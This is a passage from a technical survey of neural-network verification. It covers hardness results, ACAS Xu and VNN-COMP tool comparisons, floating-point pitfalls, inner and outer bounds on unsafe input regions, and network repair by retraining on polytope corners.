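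The 2025 competition included a benchmark built from 100 such formulas, half of them satisfiable. For a formula with v variables and c clauses, the network has one input between 0 and 1 per variable, c + 2v hidden neurons and two outputs. The following construction has exactly this size.

For the clause above, let s = x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃. If every input is 0 or 1, then ReLU(1 − s) is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause is true. To rule out inputs between 0 and 1, let y₂ be the sum of

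ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1)

over all variables. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. If the unsafe set is y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0, the network has an unsafe input exactly when the formula has a solution.

Since every variable needs its own input, this proof doesn't show that verification is hard when the number of inputs is small. In *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, Ferlez and Shoukry proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with the number of neurons. Their algorithm lists the regions between the neurons' hyperplanes and solves a linear program on each region for each output constraint. The one-layer limit keeps the number of regions polynomial, but the algorithm must also find them without trying all 2ᵐ patterns. Splitting on one neuron at a time also avoids trying every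 pattern, because the number of sets never exceeds the limit for the neurons processed so far.

They proved a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute the largest of several minimums of affine functions. The output can change from one affine function to another only on a hyperplane where the two are equal, and n affine functions give at most n(n − 1)/2 such hyperplanes for each output. Every ReLU network can be rewritten in this form, but this doesn't make deep networks easy to verify. Networks like those of Montúfar and colleagues have exponentially many affine functions, so their lattice versions would be exponentially large.

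For ordinary deep networks, multiplying the one-layer limits gives an upper limit on the number of pieces. If the number of inputs and the number of layers are fixed, this limit is polynomial in the width of the layers, and the exponent is the number of inputs times the number of layers. For ACAS Xu the exponent is 30, so the guarantee has little practical value.

### The 2020 comparison on ACAS Xu

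Yang and colleagues ran six methods on properties 1 to 4 for all 45 networks, with a five-hour limit for each network and property. The table gives total seconds, with the number of timeouts in brackets. Reluplex and the standard version of Marabou used one processor, and the other methods used eight.

| Method | Property 1 | Property 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex | over 462,208 (17) | over 153,292 (2) | 28,454 | 11,880 |
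| Marabou | over 335,933 (7) | over 160,024 (3) | 19,466 | 8,470 |
| Marabou, divided input | 99,754 | over 89,294 (2) | over 56,322 (1) | 25,110 |
| ReluVal | 467 | 28,019 | 759 | 56 |
| Exact stars (NNV) | over 711,271 (31) | over 370 (31) | 7,457 | 1,157 |
| Face lattices | 31,312 | 255 | 511 | 296 |

On property 1, ReluVal was 67 times faster than the face-lattice method. ReluVal could use interval bounds to prove the property for large parts of the input set at once, while the face-lattice method had to process all 17 million pieces.

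The face-lattice method's 255 seconds on property 2 cover only the final check, because it reused the sets computed for property 1. Its 110-fold speedup over ReluVal therefore leaves out the time spent computing those sets. On N₄,₆, for example, property 1 took 2,348 seconds and property 2 took 19.5, with the same 1,295,596 sets. NNV also reused its sets, and its 370 seconds cover only the 14 networks whose sets it had managed to compute. Starting from scratch, the face-lattice method would have needed about 31,567 seconds for property 2, slightly more than ReluVal. For both properties together, the face-lattice method took 31,567 seconds and ReluVal took 28,486.

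However, the totals obscure a real advantage, because three networks account for 98% of ReluVal's time on property 2. The table below includes all the time spent computing the reachable sets.

| Network | Verdict | ReluVal, seconds | Face lattices from scratch, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ | safe | 6,166 | 620 |
| N₄,₂ | safe | 7,842 | 933 |
| N₅,₃ | unsafe | 13,524 | 234 |

Enumeration takes a predictable amount of time, about two milliseconds per set in these tests. ReluVal's running time depends on how quickly its bounds become tight enough or its search finds a violation, and on a few networks neither happened quickly.

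The differences in running time between stars and face lattices depend more on the programs than on the representations. On N₁,₁ with property 1, NNV, which uses stars, took 4,203 seconds and the face-lattice program took 82, although both found the same 39,810 sets. But nnenum, which also uses stars, took 10 seconds on this instance. It took about 78 minutes for property 1 on all 45 networks, compared with 8.7 hours for the face-lattice program. The computers differ, but the gap between the two star programs is much larger than the gap between NNV and the face-lattice program. Programming details affected the face-lattice method too. Yang and colleagues found that Python copied the program's memory to every parallel process at each layer, so they switched to starting the processes only once, from a chosen layer.

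The counts are fairly reliable. NNV and the face-lattice program give the same number of sets in every case that both finished, except for N₄,₉ with property 4, where the face-lattice entry repeats the number from the row above and is probably a copying error. StarV's count of 376,352 sets for N₁,₆, published five years later, also matches. For N₄,₂ with property 2, the face-lattice program found 484,417 sets and nnenum found 484,555. This small difference may arise because the two programs treat extremely thin pieces differently.

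### Finding one violation or all of them

Describing all of a network's violations can take far more computation than deciding whether it has any. In the 3-SAT construction for a formula with 100 variables and one clause, finding an unsafe input is trivial, because giving one variable the right value satisfies the clause. But seven eighths of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible assignments satisfy it, and each of these is an isolated point of the unsafe input region, so a complete list would have about 10³⁰ entries.

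The same difference is smaller on ACAS Xu. ReluVal found a violation of property 2 on N₄,₆ in 0.04 seconds, while the face-lattice program took 39 minutes to compute the sets needed to describe all the violations. The difference shrinks when a network is safe, because both tasks then have to account for the whole input set. A verifier can still save time by using an over-approximation to rule out many pieces at once.

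Verifier competitions test only the first task. The table shows how many instances each of six tools solved in three of the 2025 benchmarks, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The image networks have seven layers of 250 ReLUs.

| Tool | ACAS Xu: 5 inputs, 186 instances | 3-SAT: 2 to 100 inputs, 100 instances | Images: 784 or 3,072 inputs, 180 instances |
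|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 100 | 153 |
| NeuralSAT | 186 | 100 | 152 |
| PyRAT | 185 | 59 | 148 |
| CORA | 183 | 100 | 143 |
| nnenum | 186 | 44 | 23 |
| NNV | 110 | 18 | 76 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu instance within the 116-second limit, including those that had taken ReluVal hours. They found 139 instances safe and 47 unsafe. The 2020 comparison found 45 violations of properties 1 to 4, which leaves two for the other six properties. The results of nnenum and NNV again differ widely, although both tools use star sets.

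α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, computes linear bounds on the outputs using a graphics processor. When the bounds are too loose, it splits the problem into cases and tightens them, a procedure called branch and bound. NeuralSAT combines bounds with techniques from logic solvers. nnenum matched both on ACAS Xu but solved only 23 of the 180 image instances. Exact enumeration thus remains competitive for deciding safety when there are few inputs, but not when there are hundreds.

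In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN won again and nnenum came 11th of 13 tools, according to Ladner and colleagues. Vibecheck, a new tool from the same university as nnenum, came second. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. It combines stars with zonotopes, integer programming, linear bounds and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

A tool earns ten points for proving that an instance is safe or for finding one valid counterexample. It earns nothing for a second counterexample, and no benchmark requires the unsafe input region. NNV could construct the whole region in its exact mode, but in the competition it first searches for a counterexample by simulation, then tries over-approximations, and uses exact analysis only if those fail. The competitions therefore provide no evidence of how quickly any tool can compute complete unsafe regions or whether those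 regions are correct.

### Rounding errors

Even exact methods normally run on floating-point numbers, which have about 16 significant digits. For example, if a split creates a new corner at x₁ = 1 on the edge from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the corner should be (1, 1/3), but the nearest storable number is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ smaller than 1/3. The two halves of the piece then leave out a very thin triangle if the piece lies below the edge, or include an extra one if it lies above. A set of rounded corners is therefore not guaranteed to contain the true set or to lie inside it.

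Such errors usually have little effect on the output because ReLU is continuous. If a program treats a neuron as off when it should output 10⁻¹⁵, the neuron's output is wrong by 10⁻¹⁵. Later layers can amplify the error, but the verdict is still correct if the distance between the reachable set and the unsafe set is much larger than the accumulated error. The unsafe input region can be more sensitive to these errors. Where the output changes by 10⁻⁶ per unit of input, an output error of 10⁻¹² moves the region's boundary by 10⁻⁶.

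Solving linear programs introduces a larger error. Solvers commonly accept a point that violates a constraint by up to about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷. A tool that relies on the solver may therefore keep an empty piece, which adds to the count but does little harm. A solver can also wrongly report that a very thin piece is empty, and if the tool then deletes that piece, it misses any unsafe inputs in it.

A certificate can remove this doubt. To show that no point satisfies a list of inequalities, one can multiply them by suitable non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For example, the inequalities x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 add up to 2x₁ ≤ 0, so no point that satisfies both can have x₁ ≥ 0.75. A solver can find the multipliers in floating point, and a short program can then check the sum with exact fractions. For a complete unsafe region, every piece discarded as empty would need such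 a certificate, and the matrices and vectors would have to be exact too. The organisers of the 2025 competition named proofs of "safe" verdicts as a long-term goal.

Rounding affects competition results. In 2025, some counterexamples violated a property on one computer but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the tools twice, once with no tolerance and once allowing an error of 10⁻⁶, and NNV and nnenum swapped places in the ranking. On a benchmark of 200 image instances, the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with 29 violations and NNV with 190 safe verdicts when they allowed no tolerance. These add up to 219, so at least 19 instances counted as both safe and unsafe. With the tolerance, the organisers marked exactly 19 of NNV's results as incorrect. Rounding may not be the only cause, because one of NNV's methods for large networks gives only probabilistic guarantees.

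For 2026, Ladner and colleagues required a counterexample's input to meet its constraints exactly and specified which software version computes the output. They acknowledge that this makes borderline results reproducible but doesn't settle whether they are correct, since the reference computation is also rounded. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding on ordinary processors, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

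In the 2020 comparison, Reluplex ran for 4,759 seconds on N₁,₇ and wrongly reported a violation of property 2, with the output scores −0.00, 0.30, 0.18, 0.19 and 0.20. In a violation, the first score would have to be the highest, but here it is at least 0.18 below the others, which is too large a gap to explain by rounding in the last few digits. Yang and colleagues don't identify the cause, which could be a large numerical error inside the solver or a mistake in the program. Comparing the five scores is enough to reject this answer, and running the network on a reported input exposes most false violations. A wrong "safe" verdict or a missing polytope in an unsafe region is much harder to catch, because neither comes with an input to test.

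## What can be traced back when the reachable set is approximated?

An approximate method avoids the splits that make exact methods slow by keeping a single set and replacing each ReLU with a simple convex shape that contains its graph. This over-approximates the reachable set, so tracing it back gives a region that contains every unsafe input along with some safe ones. The same shapes also give lower bounds on the output, which can prove that some inputs are unsafe. The true unsafe region includes these proven inputs and lies within the traced region, and several methods try to reduce the difference between the two without listing every linear region.

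### The triangle and the parallelogram

Suppose the value z entering a neuron runs from l to u over the current set, with l negative and u positive. Such a neuron is undecided, because it is on for some inputs and off for others. The smallest convex shape that contains the graph of its output h is the triangle defined by three inequalities:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Tran and colleagues introduced over-approximate stars, which use this triangle, alongside exact ones. Each undecided neuron adds one coefficient, for h, and three constraints to the star. A network of N neurons therefore ends with a single star with at most N extra coefficients and 3N extra constraints. The printed algorithm has a wrong constant in the third constraint, although the inequality printed beside it is correct. With l = −2, u = 2 and a centre of zero, the algorithm's constraint would be h ≤ z/2 − 1, which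 no point of the triangle satisfies, so the star would be empty.

Because zonotopes are symmetric, they can't represent this triangle and use a parallelogram instead:

uz/(u − l) ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with l ≤ z ≤ u.

The upper edge is the same as the triangle's, and the lower edge runs parallel to it through the origin. The parallelogram always has twice the area of the triangle. It takes less computation, though, because each undecided neuron adds one coefficient between −1 and 1 and no further constraints. A neuron's range over a zonotope is a simple sum, while the linear programs for a star grow with every undecided neuron. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) traces zonotopes to Girard's work in 2005 on systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches, and their first use on neural networks to Gehr and colleagues in 2018. Tools often merge or drop coefficients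 to limit their number.

The tighter shape let the over-approximate stars of Tran and colleagues prove many properties on ACAS Xu that the earlier tools DeepZ and DeepPoly could not. DeepZ uses the parallelogram, while DeepPoly uses a triangle but keeps only one of the two lower constraints. The stars were also 118 times faster than Reluplex on average, without parallel computing.

### Inputs that may be unsafe and inputs that must be

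In an exact star, all the coefficients describe the input, but in a relaxed star or zonotope, only the original ones do. The free coefficients added by the approximation can take a range of values for the same input, so each input has a range of possible outputs. Tracing back an unsafe set gives the candidates, which are the inputs with at least one unsafe possible output. Every unsafe input is a candidate because its true output is among its possible outputs, but a safe input can also be a candidate.

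In the two-neuron example, both neurons receive values between −2 and 2, so the upper edge is h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2.

An output with y₁ ≥ 1.5 is therefore possible only if x₁ ≥ −0.5. This candidate region covers 75% of the square, while the true unsafe region covers 14.1%. For example, the input (0, 0) is a candidate because its relaxed outputs go up to 2, although its true output is 0.

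The lower edges of the triangle give a bound in the other direction. Since h ≥ z for both neurons,

y₁ ≥ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁.

Every input with x₁ ≥ 0.75 is therefore unsafe, and these inputs make up 12.5% of the square. The parallelogram can't prove this, because its lower edge, h ≥ z/2, gives y₁ ≥ x₁, and x₁ never reaches 1.5 in the square. Its upper edge is the same as the triangle's, so it gives the same candidates.

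Suppose the unsafe condition is g(x) ≥ 0, where g(x) is y₁ − 1.5 in the example, and L and U are affine functions with L(x) ≤ g(x) ≤ U(x) for every input in the set. Any unsafe x has U(x) ≥ g(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs with U(x) ≥ 0 form an outer bound on the unsafe region. If L(x) ≥ 0, then g(x) ≥ 0, so the inputs with L(x) ≥ 0 form an inner bound. When an unsafe input must satisfy several inequalities, each has its own L and U. The outer bound then contains the inputs where every U(x) ≥ 0, and the inner bound contains those where every L(x) ≥ 0.

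The triangle gives a choice of lower bounds, because h ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1. Taking α = 1 for the first neuron and α = 0 for the second gives y₁ ≥ x₁ + x₂, and swapping them gives y₁ ≥ x₁ − x₂. In the example, an input is unsafe exactly when at least one of the three bounds proves it unsafe. This works because both neurons have positive weights in y₁. If one neuron had a negative weight, a lower bound on y₁ would have to use the upper edge of that neuron's triangle, where the relaxation is loose.

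Even when an outer bound isn't empty, it confines every violation to part of the input set.

### Discarding safe sets early

An approximation can also reduce the work in an exact method, because if a quick over-approximation proves that a set is safe, the set doesn't need to be split further. In their 2021 work on repair, Yang and colleagues added such a check to their exact method based on the facet-vertex incidence matrix, which stores sets by their corners.

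At an undecided neuron, each corner has both a smallest and a largest possible value of h, so every relaxed neuron doubles the number of corners. Yang and colleagues' V-zono avoids storing them all. The parallelogram has the same height everywhere, so the two values of h at any corner differ by −ul/(u − l). A V-zono therefore stores the middle value at each corner, in a list of base vertices, and half the height once, as a base vector to be added or subtracted. With m base vertices and n base vectors, it represents m × 2ⁿ points but stores only m + n vectors. Some of these points lie inside the set and are redundant but harmless.

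In the example, the middle value of h is z/2 + 0.5, and each neuron adds a base vector of length 0.5.

| Corner of the square | Values entering the neurons | Middle values of h₁ and h₂ | Middle value of y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 1) | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2 |
| B = (−1, 1) | 0, −2 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |
| C = (−1, −1) | −2, 0 | −0.5, 0.5 | 0 |
| D = (1, −1) | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 2 |

The two base vectors can add at most 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the largest possible y₁ is 3. This is above 1.5, so the check fails and the exact method must continue. If only outputs with y₁ ≥ 3.5 were unsafe, the check would have proved the network safe without any splits.

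The complete algorithm is a depth-first search:

1. Take a set at the start of a layer and over-approximate, with a V-zono, all the outputs it can lead to.
2. If these outputs don't meet the unsafe set, discard the set.
3. Otherwise, process the layer exactly, splitting the set where neurons switch.
4. Follow each resulting set to the end of the network before starting on the next one.
5. At the last layer, trace the unsafe outputs back exactly.

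The algorithm loses no unsafe inputs, because each one is always either in a set still to be processed or in an unsafe polytope already returned. This is true at the start, when the whole input set is still to be processed, and every step keeps it true. Step 2 discards a set only if an over-approximation of its outputs misses the unsafe set, so the discarded set contains no unsafe inputs. Step 3 replaces a set with parts that cover it, and step 5 returns exactly the unsafe inputs in a set. When no sets are left to process, the returned polytopes therefore contain every unsafe input and no safe ones. Only the computed reachable set is incomplete, since the algorithm never computes the exact outputs of the discarded sets.

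The argument depends on a sound test in step 2, but the test Yang and colleagues describe is unsound when several inequalities define the unsafe set. Under this test, a set counts as safe if none of its corners satisfies all the inequalities. In one of their properties, an output is unsafe if two of its entries are both at least zero. The segment from (−1, 2) to (2, −1) has no unsafe endpoint, but its midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), is unsafe. A sound test discards a set only if a single inequality fails at every point in the set. Their formula for the smallest value over a V-zono handles one inequality at a time, so their code may well use the sound test.

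Yang and colleagues compared the time and memory that the new algorithm and their earlier exact method needed for reachability analysis during retraining. One benchmark was a controller with nine inputs and 100 ReLUs that lands a simulated rocket on a barge. In 15 runs, the new algorithm was 3.3 to 6.8 times faster (4.7 on average) and used 62% to 70% less memory. They give the minimum speedup as 3.6, but their table includes a run in which the new algorithm took 997 seconds and the earlier method 3,277. The other benchmark consisted of 11 networks from HorizontalCAS, an open relative of ACAS Xu. There the new algorithm took 128 seconds in total and the earlier method 129, and both used about 5 GB of memory. Yang and colleagues explain that these computations are too small for a difference to show.

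The comparison changes both the search order and the safety check. Depth-first order alone barely affected nnenum's times on safe ACAS Xu instances, so the check probably accounts for most of the speed-up on the rocket lander.

### Using the unsafe set to tighten the bounds

Other methods bound the unsafe inputs directly, without computing them exactly. The preimage of an output set is the set of inputs that the network maps into it, so the unsafe input region is the part of the unsafe set's preimage that lies within the given input set.

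*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) computes outer bounds with an algorithm called INVPROP. For a chosen direction c, INVPROP computes a lower bound on cᵀx over the unsafe inputs. Each bound gives a half-space that contains the whole unsafe region, and several directions together give a convex polytope around it. Finding the exact minimum of cᵀx would take a mixed-integer program. INVPROP instead relaxes the ReLUs to triangles, which leaves a linear program, and solves the dual, a related problem in which every permitted choice of variables gives a valid lower bound. It can therefore improve the variables step by step on a graphics processor and stop at any time with a valid bound.

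Ordinary verifiers compute the ranges of the hidden neurons from the input set alone. INVPROP also uses the condition that the output must be unsafe. Suppose an earlier step has shown that every unsafe input in the example has x₁ ≥ a. The values entering both neurons are then at least a − 1 for these inputs, and the upper edges of the triangles become h ≤ 2(z + 1 − a)/(3 − a). Adding them gives

y₁ ≤ 4(x₁ + 1 − a)/(3 − a),

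and y₁ ≥ 1.5 now requires x₁ ≥ 0.125 + 0.625a. Starting from a = −1, the edge of the square, the bound moves to −0.5, then to about −0.19, then to 0.01, and it approaches 1/3. The candidate region shrinks from 75% of the square towards 33.3% without a single split.

The smallest convex set that contains the unsafe region is the rectangle x₁ ≥ 0.5, so no convex outer bound can be smaller than 25%. A tighter bound requires dividing the input set and bounding each part separately, which INVPROP can also do.

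Kotha and colleagues tested INVPROP on three problems. The ratio in the table is the volume of the outer bound divided by the volume of the true region, which they estimated from a million samples.

| Problem | Method | Ratio | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object on a line, ten steps back from an obstacle | ReBreach-LP, input divided | 4,021 | 42.9 |
| | INVPROP | 1.46 | 17.9 |
| Inputs that a classifier accepts as familiar | Mixed-integer program | 1.47 | 1,562 |
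| | INVPROP | 4.39 | 3.8 |
| | INVPROP, input divided into four | 1.14 | 12.0 |

ReBreach-LP was the best available method for the first problem. Repeated tightening was essential there, and reduced the volume of the bound by four orders of magnitude. In the second problem, four rough convex bounds fit better than a single bound from the much slower mixed-integer program, because the true region is not convex. In the third problem, a flying robot with six state variables, INVPROP took 214 seconds to produce a bound with a volume of 0.0000249, while ReBreach-LP took 662 seconds to produce one with a volume of 0.064. Kotha and colleagues describe this as a 257-fold improvement, but the two volumes differ by a factor of about 2,570.

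The same idea speeds up ordinary verification. A verifier looking for a violation can assume that the output is unsafe and tighten the hidden ranges accordingly. If the assumption leads to a contradiction, the network is safe. Kotha and colleagues added this to α,β-CROWN and tried it on an object detector with 167,000 neurons. The original tool verified 48 of 116 difficult instances, and the extended one verified six more. They applied the output condition only to the last two hidden layers, because the computation needed to tighten every layer against every other grows with the square of the depth. For networks with many inputs, the method is also limited mostly to boxes, since more complicated shapes need too many directions.

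### Shared zonotope coefficients

A zonotope makes this step a matter of multiplying matrices. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, start from the observation that the input zonotope and the output zonotope use the same coefficients. Let the input be c₀ + G₀β, with every entry of β between −1 and 1. After relaxation, the output has the form

y = c + Gβ + Hγ,

where γ holds the free coefficients of the undecided neurons. If the unsafe set is Ay ≤ b, the β of every unsafe input satisfies

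AGβ ≤ b − Ac + |AH|1.

Here |AH|1 is the sum of the absolute values in each row of AH. This is the most the free coefficients can contribute towards making an output unsafe. If no neuron is undecided, this term is zero, which leaves the exact traced inequality. In the example, y₁ = 1 + x₁ + 0.5γ₁ + 0.5γ₂, and the formula again gives x₁ ≥ −0.5.

When several inequalities define the unsafe set, the formula lets γ take a different value in each. It can therefore keep an input that no single value of γ would make unsafe, but it never removes an unsafe input.

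The new inequality shrinks the input set, and relaxing the network again on the smaller set gives a tighter output set. In the example, this produces the same sequence of bounds as before. Koller and colleagues apply this refinement up to eight times and otherwise split the set, by cutting either an input range or an undecided neuron. Their method also works for activation functions other than ReLU, since a zonotope can enclose them in a similar way.

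The shared coefficients can also be used to find candidate counterexamples. The program picks the coefficients that push the output furthest into the unsafe set, keeps β, discards γ and runs the network on the resulting input. In the example, this gives x₁ = 1, and x₂ = 0 because its coefficient has no effect on the relaxed y₁. The network's true output then has y₁ = 2, which is a real violation. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers, this method found violations in 647 instances within 50 rounds, compared with 257 for a standard gradient-based attack.

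Koller and colleagues built the method into CORA, a MATLAB toolbox, and measured the effect of shrinking the input set:

| | ACAS Xu, without | ACAS Xu, with | Sentences, without | Sentences, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subproblems | 1,611 | 652 | 4,402 | 1,529 |
| Longest time, seconds | 32.5 | 15.1 | 19.9 | 12.4 |
| Instances solved | 99.5% | 99.5% | 80.8% | 89.2% |

Each round takes longer, up to 303 milliseconds instead of 119 on ACAS Xu, but the program needs far fewer rounds. It stops at its first counterexample, so these times don't measure how tightly the method could enclose a complete unsafe region.

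### Splitting to narrow both bounds

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, compute both inner and outer bounds. Their tool, also called PREMAP, finds affine lower and upper bounds on each output condition and turns them into two polytopes using the rule for L and U. It then divides the input set and repeats this on each part. The result is a union of non-overlapping polytopes that is a valid bound whenever the user stops.

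PREMAP can cut the range of one input in half or split at an undecided neuron. Suppose first that it cuts the example's square at x₁ = 0. On the left half, the values entering the neurons run from −2 to 1, so y₁ ≤ (2x₁ + 4)/3 ≤ 4/3, and the left half is safe. On the right half, the same calculation gives y₁ ≤ 4(x₁ + 1)/3, so the candidates are the inputs with x₁ ≥ 0.125.

Now suppose it splits at the first neuron instead. Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the neuron's output is exactly x₁ + x₂, and relaxing only the second neuron leaves the inputs with 3x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 as candidates. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the candidates are the inputs with x₁ − x₂ ≥ 1. The table gives the resulting bounds as shares of the square, using the best single lower bound on each part.

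| Split | Inner bound | Outer bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 75% |
| Input, at x₁ = 0 | 12.5% | 43.8% |
| First neuron | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| Both neurons | 14.1% | 14.1% |

After both splits, nothing is left to relax, so the two bounds agree. Zhang and colleagues prove that splitting on neurons eventually settles any question about what share of the inputs has a given property. In the worst case, this means enumerating the pieces.

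The order of the splits therefore matters a lot. PREMAP always splits the part where the polytope and the true region differ most in volume, which it estimates by sampling. When it cuts an input range, it tries each input and keeps the cut that improves the volume most. When it splits at a neuron, it picks one that divides the sampled inputs most evenly. It also adjusts the slopes α of the lower edges, and the multipliers that enforce earlier splits, to make the inner bound larger or the outer bound smaller. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN adjust the same quantities to improve the bound on the worst-case output, but the line that does this best may enclose a poor share of the region.

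Sampling only guides these choices, so sampling errors can't put a safe input into an inner bound, but the stated percentages depend on how the program computes volumes. A claim such as "at least 90% of these inputs are safe" requires an inner bound on the safe inputs and a reliable figure for that bound's volume.

The developers compared PREMAP with INVPROP and with Matoba and Fleuret's 2020 exact method, which divides the input space into linear regions. The network has two inputs and two hidden layers of ten ReLUs, and assigns each position on a square to one of four parking lots. For each lot, the table gives the bound's volume divided by the true volume, then the time in seconds.

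| Lot | Exact method | PREMAP inner | PREMAP outer | INVPROP inner | INVPROP outer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 polytopes, 3,111 s | 0.957, 1.1 s | 1.092, 1.1 s | 0.921, 2.6 s | 1.043, 0.9 s |
| 2 | 20 polytopes, 3,197 s | 0.948, 1.2 s | 1.074, 1.3 s | 0.895, 2.2 s | 1.051, 0.8 s |
| 3 | 7 polytopes, 3,184 s | 0.952, 1.1 s | 1.098, 1.1 s | 0.906, 2.3 s | 1.083, 0.9 s |
| 4 | 15 polytopes, 3,207 s | 0.922, 1.1 s | 1.061, 1.0 s | 0.915, 2.4 s | 1.058, 0.8 s |

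INVPROP by itself computes only outer bounds, so its inner figures presumably come from bounding the inputs outside the region and taking what remains. PREMAP has the better inner bound for every lot, and INVPROP has the better outer bound. But PREMAP stops once it reaches a target ratio, so its figures don't show the best it could do.

Exact computation can be much faster than the times for the exact method suggest. Ten neurons with two inputs allow at most 56 pieces, so the two layers allow at most 56² = 3,136. The face-lattice program needed about two milliseconds per piece on the much larger ACAS Xu networks. At that rate it would finish this network in under seven seconds, so the 50 minutes reflect the particular implementation used. Approximation becomes necessary when a network has many more inputs and undecided neurons than this one.

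### Images and statistical guarantees

Dividing the input ranges doesn't work for images, because halving each of d ranges once gives 2ᵈ parts. Splitting on neurons avoids this, but convolutional networks usually have too many undecided neurons for the original PREMAP. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version, PREMAP2. After each split, it passes tighter bounds back to the other neurons, and it chooses the next neuron more carefully. On control tasks, it was at least ten times faster than PREMAP.

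The main image example for PREMAP2 is a patch attack, in which stickers or a patch of sunlight cover part of a traffic sign. The input set contains every possible colouring of the patch, while the rest of the image stays fixed. PREMAP2 bounds the share of colourings that change the classification, whereas an ordinary verifier would report one such colouring. Within the time limit, PREMAP2 completed three times as many non-trivial cases as PREMAP. It can also give confidence intervals for the volumes and weight some inputs as more likely than others.

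Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty as well as exactness. They note that computing preimage bounds is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, which is thought to be much harder than finding one. Their method, RF-ProVe, trains a random forest, a collection of randomised decision trees, to pick out candidate regions where the outputs have a given property, then resamples these regions to refine them. It gives statistical guarantees on the share of inputs in the chosen regions that have the property, and on the share of all inputs with the property that fall in those regions.

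Such regions are neither strict inner bounds nor strict outer bounds. A region of supposedly safe inputs may contain a few unsafe ones, and a small group of unsafe inputs may lie outside every region the method returns. These errors are acceptable when estimating how often a network fails on random inputs. The regions are much weaker evidence of safety when an attacker chooses the input, because the attacker needs only one unsafe input that the method missed.

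## How are unsafe input regions used to repair a network?

Repairing a network means changing it so that it satisfies a safety property it violated. One approach turns the corners of the unsafe input region into training examples, retrains the network and verifies it again. Retraining can alter the network anywhere, so its only guarantee comes from the final verification. Another approach uses a linear program to edit the network's affine functions directly, with a guarantee that the repair holds on the chosen regions. Some of these edits worsen the network's behavior on other inputs, and the most local ones correct very little beyond the regions they target.

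### Training on the corners of the unsafe region

Yang and colleagues repair a network in a loop:

1. Compute all the unsafe input polytopes for every safety property. If there are none, stop, because the network is safe.
2. List the corners of these polytopes and the network's output at each corner.
3. For each of these outputs, find the nearest point on the boundary between unsafe and safe outputs, and set a target just past it.
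4. Retrain the network on the corners and their targets.
5. Return to step 1 with the new weights.

Step 2 takes almost no extra work because the method already stores each polytope by its corners. Step 3 uses the nearest safe output so that retraining changes the network as little as possible.

In the two-neuron example, the unsafe region consists of a trapezoid and two triangles, which have six different corners in total. Outputs with y₁ ≥ 1.5 are unsafe. At (1, 1) the output is (2, 2). The nearest safe outputs have y₁ just under 1.5 and the same y₂, so the target could be (1.49, 2). At (0.5, 1) the output is (1.5, 1.5), and the target is (1.49, 1.5).

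Suppose that retraining lowers both weights leading into y₁ from 1 to 0.745. The largest y₁ on the square is now 1.49, so the network passes the next verification. But y₁ has also changed at safe inputs, because nothing in the loop confines the change to the unsafe region. At (0.5, 0), for example, y₁ has dropped from 1 to 0.745.

### Are the corners enough?

An unsafe polytope contains infinitely many inputs, but the loop trains on only a few of them. The argument for this is that the worst violation in each polytope occurs at a corner. Within one polytope, the output at any input is a weighted average of the outputs at the corners. If the loss (the number training is meant to reduce) is a convex function of the output, the loss at that input is at most the same weighted average of the corner losses, so it can't exceed the largest corner loss.

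In the example, the loss could be max(0, y₁ − 1.5). This loss is convex, so if an affine function has zero loss at every corner of a polytope, it has zero loss throughout the polytope.

The distance to the nearest safe output is not always convex. Suppose that the unsafe set is the square 0 ≤ y₁ ≤ 1, 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ 1, and that the network returns its input unchanged on a piece that contains this square. The unsafe polytope is then the same square. Its corners are at distance zero from the nearest safe output, and its centre is at distance 0.5. If every corner output moves outwards by 0.01, the output at the centre moves by at most 0.01, because it is the average of the four. The corners would then be safe, but the centre would be nearly as far from a safe output as before. This can happen whenever several inequalities together define the unsafe set.

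The argument also holds only if the network stays affine on the polytope, but retraining moves the boundaries between pieces, and one could cross the old polytope. For instance, the tent function 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) is zero at both ends of the interval from 0 to 1. If outputs of at least 0.5 are unsafe, both ends are safe but the middle half is not. New violations can also appear in pieces that were safe before.

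So the corners are a sensible choice of training examples, but fitting them doesn't prove that the new network is safe. Step 1 of the last round proves that by checking the entire input set with the final weights. The loop isn't guaranteed to reach a round that passes this check, because each round of training might leave some violations in place or create new ones.

### When there are no correct outputs to train on

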